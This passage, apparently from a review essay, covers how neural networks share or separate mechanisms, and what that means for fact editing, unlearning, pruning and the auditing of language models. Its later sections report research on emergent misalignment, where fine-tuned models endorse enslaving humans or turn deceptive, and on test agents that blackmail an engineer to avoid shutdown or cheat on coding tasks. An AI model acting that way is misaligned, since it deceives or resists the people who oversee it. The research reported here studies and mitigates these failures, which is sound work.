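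If task 2 also has its own weight $v$, and both tasks require 1, then any weights with $w+u=1$ and $w+v=1$ solve both tasks perfectly. Gradient descent from zero moves $w$ twice as fast as the other two and stops at $w=2/3$, $u=v=1/3$. Each task then gets a third of its total from its own weight, although $w=1$ would solve both tasks without $u$ or $v$. Once the error is zero, nothing removes this duplication. This is a mild form of fracture, and it arises even though the tasks don't conflict. Switching off $u$ would damage only task 1, so a researcher who didn't test $w$ might infer that task 1 has a specialised mechanism.

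Larger simulations give some support to interference as a cause of modularity. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews work in which networks became modular when their goals kept changing, most strongly when new goals recombined the same subgoals. Training on several tasks also promoted modularity in image-recognition networks and recurrent networks. But networks also became modular in a constant environment if connections were penalised, so modularity doesn't prove past interference. Evolutionary arguments for specialisation use the same idea, with selection in place of gradient descent.

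Tasks that have nothing in common don't reliably end up in separate parts of a network either, because training doesn't push them apart when sharing neurons does no harm. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two families of parity skills that used entirely different bits. They removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one family recoverable with a little retraining. Some skills from the other family often survived, which means the two families were entangled. In other networks, which differed only in their random starting point, the families were separate enough for one to disappear.

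### From small models to language models

The thresholds don't carry over to web text because nobody knows how to divide it into tasks and count them, a difficulty Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. "General" also has a limited meaning in these experiments. Ridge regression works for any eight weights and the induction head for any ten-state chain, but neither experiment tested whether one mechanism would solve unrelated problems. The parity experiment comes closer, because one skill can contribute to another, but both skills still involve computing parities.

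The directions of the effects are more likely to hold, and they suggest that models should handle different kinds of content with different kinds of mechanism. A model can't work out that Peru's capital is Lima from the capitals of other countries. Because there is no general solution, it has to store each fact, and whether it does depends largely on how often the fact appears. Addition has a general solution, and very different texts require it. Frequency and shared substructure therefore both favour a shared mechanism for addition, which fits the reuse that Feucht and colleagues found in questions about months and hours.

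Training conditions that favour a general solution don't guarantee a tidy one. Many partial rules can cover the limited range of sums that Llama 3 computes in one pass, much as a model can memorise a limited set of chains. Qwen3-4B seems to use a single approximate procedure for long numbers, as we would expect if a wider range of cases favours a general solution. But the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that explanation.

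Capacity is the pressure whose effect is hardest to extrapolate from the small experiments to language models. Larger models memorised more in those experiments, but Anthropic's researchers found more sharing between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The small experiments held the data fixed as the models grew, whereas companies usually train larger language models on more text, and a model that rarely sees the same passage twice has less chance to memorise it. Experiments that vary size and data separately in real language models could distinguish these effects.

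Training must also be able to reach a general solution. Zhang and Chen's standard transformer never learned a general way to combine two stored facts, although its training data included examples of combining them.

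## Editing and removing one capability

A developer may want to remove one piece of knowledge or one skill from a trained model, such as a private phone number or an understanding of dangerous pathogens, and keep everything else. Researchers call this unlearning. It also tests how the model is organised, because a narrow, separate mechanism should be easier to remove than a shared one.

Suppose someone wants to stop the invented addition models from adding in Python code. In the three-adder model, deleting the code adder removes that ability. In the one-adder model, deleting only the converter for code would appear to work equally well, but the shared adder would still work, and a little further training could create a new converter. A skill made of many partial rules, like the arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied, should survive the loss of some of them.

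A good removal therefore has to lower performance on the target without harming performance on anything else, and the effect has to last when the model is trained further. Researchers usually measure the first two requirements with a forget set, made up of examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, made up of examples of what it should keep.

### Rewriting a single fact

Changing one fact is the simplest case. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the prediction wrong, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. They call this form of activation patching "causal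 tracing".

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks contributed much more at that token than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

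Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP block as a store of keys and values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes as the key $k_*$ the block's average internal activity when the model reads "Space Needle" in various contexts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

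where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. For any other key $k$, its output shifts by a fraction of the same change:

$$f=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

If $C$ were the identity matrix, the edit would not change the output for a key at right angles to $k_*$, and a key of the same length as $k_*$ at 60 degrees to it would get half the change. The damage to other facts therefore depends on how much their keys overlap with the edited fact's key.

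The edits did little damage in practice. In 7,500 tests with false facts, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one after the edit, and it did so 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. On similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the new facts just as reliably but lowered that figure to 40.4%. An edit works in only one direction, so changing the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" requires a second edit. Models seem to store the two directions of a fact separately, which is consistent with this limit.

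### Where a fact is and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that locating a fact in GPT-J with causal tracing barely helped predict how well an edit to a given layer would work. ROME's success had made it natural to assume that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. Of the 652 facts tested, causal tracing placed many outside the layers that researchers usually edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between how strongly a fact was traced to the layer and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

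Tracing may have explained little partly because there was little variation to explain. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing was hardly more useful where results varied more, explaining at most an additional 3.2% of the variance across four editing methods and several versions of the task, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP block could hold any fact. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition from one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. An edit that works this way leaves the old entry in place, which matters a great deal to someone trying to delete a fact, though perhaps not to someone correcting an outdated one.

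Causal tracing might also have pointed to the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 3,600 questions and answers about invented authors. Then they picked 10% of the MLP neurons at random and taught the models another 400 questions and answers by changing only those neurons' value vectors. They then tried to make the models forget the 400 by changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

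Knowing which neurons held the new facts gave no reliable advantage with any of four unlearning methods. With one method, the trade-off between forgetting and retention in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.619 for those neurons and 0.625 for the others (higher is better). Lee and colleagues also tried to make each MLP block reproduce its output from before the 400 additions. This worked about as well with the other neurons as with the ones that held the new facts.

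This can happen because an MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, so some neurons can cancel what others add. The experiment therefore shows that a model can stop producing a fact without a change to the neurons that store it, but it doesn't show that the fact is gone. The design also gave edits to the right neurons little chance to show an advantage. The models had used all their parameters, including the chosen 10%, to learn the 3,600 facts they were supposed to keep, so an edit confined to those neurons could still damage those facts.

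In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) separated the facts to be forgotten from the facts to be kept. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, divided into three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept. For each group, they randomly chose 5% of the weights from a pool containing most of the model's weights, and training on that group's details changed only the chosen weights. Ordinary text, which made up much of the training data, could change any weight.

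They then measured how well each unlearning method found the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of the unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored only 0.515 but still suppressed the addresses well. A simple method given the correct weights to change scored 0.915, suppressed the addresses about as well and did less damage to the rest.

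The simple method's results also lasted better in one respect. After further training on other people's details, its models produced fewer of the forgotten email addresses. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, the best existing method lasted equally well. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting helps erase knowledge rather than hide it. That is plausible, but the methods they compared differ in more than where they act. The evidence would be stronger if the simple method had done worse on an equally large random set of weights, the comparison Lee and colleagues made.

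Knowing exactly where a model stores a fact may help little in choosing the best place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also put facts into known sets of parameters, and their localization score identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981 on the same kind of scale). But the set that stored the fact was the better one to change for only 17 of 36 facts, about the rate expected by chance. A low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

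The best place to change also depended on the method. When Qian and colleagues chose parameters separately for two closely related unlearning methods, the two sets shared only about a quarter of their parameters. Knowing where a model stores a fact is evidently not enough to determine the best place to change it.

Localization may be more useful if it identifies what a part does instead of how much it affects the answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue that knowing the mechanisms can make editing and unlearning more precise, and they found that results differed starkly depending on how they chose the components to change. For facts about athletes, they located the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport and distinguished them from later parts that extract the sport for the answer. They reason that editing the later parts leaves the sport in the residual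 stream, where other components could still read it.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified vectors in the weights of two open models that represent particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, while directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge. So at least some knowledge has an identifiable location in the weights, and an unlearning method can pass a test of the model's answers while leaving that knowledge largely intact.

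### Confining a subject during training

Developers don't have to accept whatever arrangement training happens to produce. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe selective gradient masking, which steers one subject into chosen parameters while the model is learning. Their main test was to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They then treated the training text in three ways:

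| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology (3.7% of the tokens) | The whole model reads the text, but only the reserved parameters change |
| A random 10% of the other articles | The reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| The remaining articles | Training proceeds as usual and can change every parameter |

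After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero permanently. The biology articles pass through the whole network during training, so the reserved parameters need to hold only what biology adds to the model's general knowledge of language. These parameters are a little like a removable shelf in Samuels's library that holds the books on one subject.

An alternative to masking is to leave biology articles out of the training data, but some biology will remain in articles about medicine or the environment. Shilov and colleagues found that masking worked better. At any level of performance on other topics, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

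Masking can work on unlabelled text because the separation reinforces itself. In a smaller experiment, researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise, Spanish text mostly changed those parameters even without a mask. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

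The removal was also fairly durable. Shilov and colleagues retrained the biology-free models on biology until they matched an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens of biology text after masking or the strictest filtering, but only 13 million after a standard unlearning method. The masked model may have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly worse in general. Late in the retraining, it had no advantage over a less strictly filtered model that was equally good on other topics.

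With masking, a developer would need about 5–6% more computation to reach the same performance on general knowledge. The developer also has to choose the subject before training starts. The models were tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt.

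Since such a small penalty produces so much separation, a subject's knowledge apparently doesn't need to be spread through the network for the model to work well. Ordinary training probably spreads it only because nothing discourages this, as in the parity networks.

### What separation saves

The masking method also made it possible to test the long-held assumption that unlearning one area of knowledge without damaging another is harder when the two are more entangled, meaning that they share more structure inside the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They point out that earlier studies had varied the data or the method instead.

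They trained six models with the same design, size and Wikipedia text as Shilov and colleagues' biology model. The first was trained normally throughout, and the other five used selective gradient masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. This time they did not delete the reserved parameters, because they used masking only to produce models in which biology was more or less separate from everything else.

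Wybitul and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' final-layer activity on biology articles with their activity on articles about unrelated topics. By all three of their measures, the difference in activity grew with more masking. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fell into a more entangled group and a more separated one. As a control, they compared unrelated topics with biology's neighbours (medicine, chemistry and the environment). The masking had treated these two groups alike, but activity on them also moved apart, though only a quarter to a third as much.

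They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, without telling the methods anything about how the models had been trained. They compared the damage at the point where the error on biology text had risen by 0.4. At that point a model gives the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability it gave before, since $e^{-0.4}\approx 0.67$. The last two columns show how much less damage the most separated models suffered than the ordinary one:

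| Method | How it works | Damage to unrelated topics | Damage to neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the error on biology text, especially where the model was confident, while training on other text | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes a middle layer's activity on biology text in random directions and holds it steady on other text | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |
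| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other text while moving the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |

The result for weight divergence is weak because the differences between models were small compared with the margins of error. Separation helped this method least, possibly because the method never uses biology text. Representation misdirection did so little damage to any model that its fourfold difference is between two very small numbers, and one of the three more entangled models did about as well as the separated ones. The evidence is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the results for the separated and more entangled models form two distinct groups.

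This is good evidence that shared structure causes some of the damage in unlearning, as the shared-mechanism picture predicts, but it isn't quite proof. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking could have changed other properties of the models. For example, masking separates biology from other subjects and also gathers it into a few parameters, and either change could make it easier to remove. They repeated each unlearning run five times but compared only six trained models, and they didn't test whether the biology stayed forgotten.

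### Removing knowledge from finished models

Selective masking, LACUNA and Lee and colleagues' experiment all put knowledge into chosen parameters. They show what is possible when a model has a certain structure, but not whether ordinary models have it. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary model was the most entangled of the six. Two November 2026 reports on ordinary open models reached very different conclusions about the prospects for removal.

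Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge from three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped activity between the two to find which weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks the hazardous answer depended on. Within those matrices, they looked for the directions of activity that best distinguished the hazardous questions from the harmless ones. They removed the part of these directions that other tasks did not appear to use, then made small further changes to the same matrices.

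The method lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Training the whole model to get the questions wrong caused about as much forgetting but kept only 87.4% of general performance. The general tests included other multiple-choice exams, so the method can't have worked mainly by disabling heads that handle lettered answers, like those Bair and colleagues found in smaller models.

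The results fall between the narrow and shared pictures. The top 20% of modules accounted for 47–58% of the total causal effect, depending on the model, compared with 20% if the effect had been spread evenly and nearly all of it if the knowledge had been fully localized. Changing 1% of Qwen's parameters lowered accuracy to 41.2%. Changing 5% lowered it only a little more, to 38.8%, but reduced retained general performance from 96.1% to 91.8%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from changing a small share of the parameters, and changing more of them did more damage to other abilities.

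An accuracy of 38.9% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Das and Roy also report that enough further training could partly restore the knowledge, although doing so took longer than with other methods.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested existing methods for removing harmless facts and programming skills from public models with up to 8 billion parameters. None removed a capability both selectively and durably.

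The two reports can be reconciled because they apply different standards. Das and Roy showed that a method that uses a model's internal structure can do better than methods that ignore it. Proud and Fram set a much higher standard, a removal that developers could rely on, and Das and Roy's own results on recovery suggest that their method would not meet it either. Neither report supports the simplest version of the narrow picture, in which each capability has its own parts that can be deleted without consequences. But Das and Roy's finding that a core of modules has so much influence suggests that capabilities do not all depend equally on the whole network.

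### Facts and skills

Most of these experiments remove facts, which should be the easiest case. A model can't work out a stranger's phone number from the rest of what it knows, so once the number is gone, somebody has to supply it again. Skills, however, overlap with one another. Someone who wants a model to forget Perl, for example, will want it to keep Python, and the two languages share variables, loops and much other structure. Whatever the model keeps for Python would also help it relearn Perl. Proud and Fram observed that programming skills break down differently from isolated facts when researchers try to remove them.

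Facts and skills may also depend on different parts of the network. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares unlearning biology knowledge with unlearning induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. It notes that studies of unlearning often report large benefits from localization, but its own tests of further training found no such advantage in general. It attributes the difference to those studies mostly targeting knowledge, which depends on MLP blocks. The circuits there change relatively little as training continues, so a map made beforehand stays accurate. This is a reasonable explanation for why localization might help more with facts, but it doesn't fit well with the results of Lee and colleagues, who worked entirely with facts in MLP blocks and found no benefit.

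A mechanism like induction is a poor target for removal because it serves so many tasks. The addition neurons that Llama uses for months, weekdays and hours pose the same problem. Deleting them to stop the model from doing sums should also stop it from working out dates.

### Cutting a general model down to one job

A developer can also do the reverse, keeping one skill and deleting everything else. Michaud and colleagues tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI* by pruning, or permanently deleting parts of a network. If a model's skills are separate, pruning should produce a smaller model that performs the chosen skill as well as the original.

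Plain pruning had not reliably separated the two families of skills in Michaud and colleagues' small parity networks. They then trained the networks further on one family, with a penalty that favours removing all of a neuron's weights together over shrinking many neurons' weights a little. Afterwards they could delete more neurons without harming that family, and they couldn't recover the other family at any level of pruning. As with selective masking, training created the separation.

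They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, into a Python specialist. They estimated how much each MLP neuron mattered for predicting Python and deleted the least important ones first. The model got worse quickly, even with only a small share of the neurons deleted, but a modest amount of further training on Python restored most of the lost performance. For a given model size and amount of training data, deleting neurons and then retraining produced better small models than training from scratch or training a new model to imitate a larger one.

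Surprisingly, after a moderate amount of retraining, a model that had lost random parts did as well as one that had lost the parts least important for Python. Michaud and colleagues infer that Llama doesn't have separate sets of neurons for Python and everything else, or at least that their method couldn't find them.

This may not conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that different kinds of task depend on largely different neurons, though it seems to. Tasks differ sharply only in the neurons that matter most to each, and pruning on this scale leaves a large share of the network in place. Predicting Python files is also much broader than choosing between "is" and "are", since the files contain English comments, arithmetic and names from many fields. Equal performance *after* retraining fits either view, because the skill may have been spread so widely that it survived the loss of random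 parts, or retraining may have rebuilt specialised parts that pruning had removed.

Michaud and colleagues explain why this question matters for building narrow systems. If a model's generality comes from many task-specific circuits, it should be possible in principle to move the relevant ones into a small specialist model without losing quality. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, a specialist might need most of the original model to perform as well. Their experiments with pruned models don't settle which is true, partly because they tested the models only on Python and not on the skills that pruning was supposed to remove.

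## Monitoring and auditing

Developers who can't reliably remove a dangerous capability have to monitor how the model uses it, and the difficulty depends partly on how the model is organised. If a few general mechanisms drive its behaviour, one of them might determine what kind of character the model plays. A monitor that read this mechanism's activity would work on medical questions, code and emails, but a fault in the mechanism would also affect all of them. If behaviour depends on many narrow mechanisms, a fault in one affects only the contexts that use it, but overseers have to check each context separately.

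Whether a model relies on many narrow mechanisms or a few general ones matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a model works in 1,000 kinds of context, and an auditor tests 50 of them at random without finding a problem. If any fault would show up everywhere, the auditor has practically ruled one out. If each context can have its own faults, 58 of the 1,000 could be faulty and the auditor would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all. Real audits provide weaker evidence than this, because auditors can't sample contexts that nobody has thought of.

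OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. This mix suggests that no single signal covers everything.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that some dispositions are general is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions 20% of the time, for example by writing that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o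 never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code did not have it either when the user in the examples had asked for such code, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

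The misalignment is broad but appears in only a minority of answers. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% rate comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate on a wider set of 48 was 6%. At 6%, an auditor who asked ten questions once each would see nothing wrong about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), if the answers were independent. An internal signal that was present on every question would be much more useful.

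### Features for a bad character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a signal of this kind in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of the model's middle layer into 2.1 million features. Then they fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and looked for features that had become more active on 44 test questions. They added the top 1,000 features to the original model's activity, one at a time, to see which caused misalignment.

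The most effective feature was one called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other leading features concerned sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens a bad character because this makes such advice more likely, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. Consistent with this explanation, Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a model that had never been trained to behave as an assistant.

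The toxic persona feature looks like a good monitor. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

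However, Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that provoked it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to pick them out, which might be hard. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the 200 features that changed most in each direction, and most had no apparent connection with alignment. Still, features for manipulation, sarcasm, role play and requests to bypass restrictions became stronger in every model it examined.

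*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one simpler way to find such a signal, using the persona vectors that Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's activity when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be kind. Narrow fine-tuning moved models along these vectors, which could account for their broader misbehaviour.

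Nadaf used a similar contrast to show that the structure exists before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, so the difference in activity had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, he kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random directions would score 0.0008.

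Without intervention, a model fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The second result is stronger than the first, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour from the bad advice in its training data, so it had nothing to generalise. Nadaf also tested only one model. In that model, insecure code caused no more misaligned answers (1.8–5.2%) than the same code presented as teaching material (4.5–8.0%). The contrast that first suggested a role for intent therefore did not appear in this model's answers, although the first step of training showed a small difference in the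 expected direction.

### How far the effect spreads

Emergent misalignment fades with distance from the training data, whereas a change of character ought to affect every conversation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 questions from real users. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far the original model's activity on each question was from its average activity on the training prompts. The greater this distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They picked the best layer each time, which makes the correlation look slightly stronger, but many other layers gave a similar pattern. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such trend.

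In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven, and they too could use activity from before the fine-tuning to predict where it would appear.

Format is part of this distance. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as conversational advice, and found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment in code format as in conversational format. Betley and colleagues had earlier asked models trained on insecure code to answer inside a Python template. Misaligned answers increased in all of the models, including some that had seemed fine on the plain questions and so would have passed an audit in ordinary prose.

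The internal signal may not be universal either. Li and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model from differences in its average activity. In Olmo, a 32-billion-parameter model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 perpendicular), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

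This doesn't directly contradict the toxic persona result, because an average difference includes everything that fine-tuning changed. Suppose two directions share a part of length 1, and each also has a part of length 5 that is perpendicular to everything in the other. Their cosine is

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+5^2}\approx 0.04$$

so a real common feature can hide in directions that look unrelated. A sparse autoencoder might find it where an average would not. But this can't explain why removing one direction made the other model worse, and Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o, so the models may simply differ.

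Misaligned models also misbehave in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. To compare behaviours that were common beforehand with ones that were rare, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

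$$\Delta_b=\frac{r'_b-r_b}{1-r_b}$$

Here $r_b$ and $r'_b$ are the rates of behaviour $b$ before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 50% to 70%, for instance, gives 0.4.

Scores on the usual eight questions predicted the average change well across the 104 fine-tuned models, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B had an average change of 0.079, but its change in deception was 0.425. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on the usual questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

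Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some of these differences may come from random variation between training runs. But Wang and colleagues found that different features caused different misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. Several fairly general dispositions, mixed in different proportions, would fit both studies better than a single switch between good and evil. An overseer would then need to monitor a handful of signals, far fewer than one per context.

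Susceptibility varies widely between models too. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models. The fine-tuning method could change the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues think this may have limited the effect, so the low figure might not mean that Qwen is robust.

It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with 35 short training steps on secure code or good health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found a similarly fast recovery but attributed most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. The paper found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

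### Good behaviour that stays close to its examples

Efforts to improve a model often have narrower effects than these efforts to make one worse. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, an AI agent with a strong goal could protect that goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

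The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with about 10,000 examples, and then with other kinds of data:

| Training data | Misaligned choices on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
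| The same with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI helped the user think it through. The AI had no dilemma of its own and took no actions. This data still worked as well on the test as about 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

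The models differed more in separate audits, where training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misaligned behaviour and the model trained on advice did best overall. The production models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had the training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

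Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than only showing it the behaviour. The table supports this for the test itself. Reasons don't seem to have been enough for the audits, because the larger set of similar dilemmas included ethical reasoning and still did not carry over. The advice data differed in combining reasons with situations unlike the test. The quality of its answers also mattered. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, almost all of the benefit disappeared.

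Other results also suggest that Claude's good behaviour was tied to particular contexts. In one of the fictional tests, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Its safety training was almost entirely conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not involve blackmail.

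The problem extended beyond one test. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training against specific failures can also work outside the setting it was developed in. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out methods that fitted only one of them.

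Small transformers learned a general method of regression only when they had trained on enough different tasks, and something similar may apply here. Ten thousand versions of one dilemma may count as only one task. Kutasov and colleagues also got better results from more varied training, even when the variation was as slight as listing software tools that the model had no reason to use.

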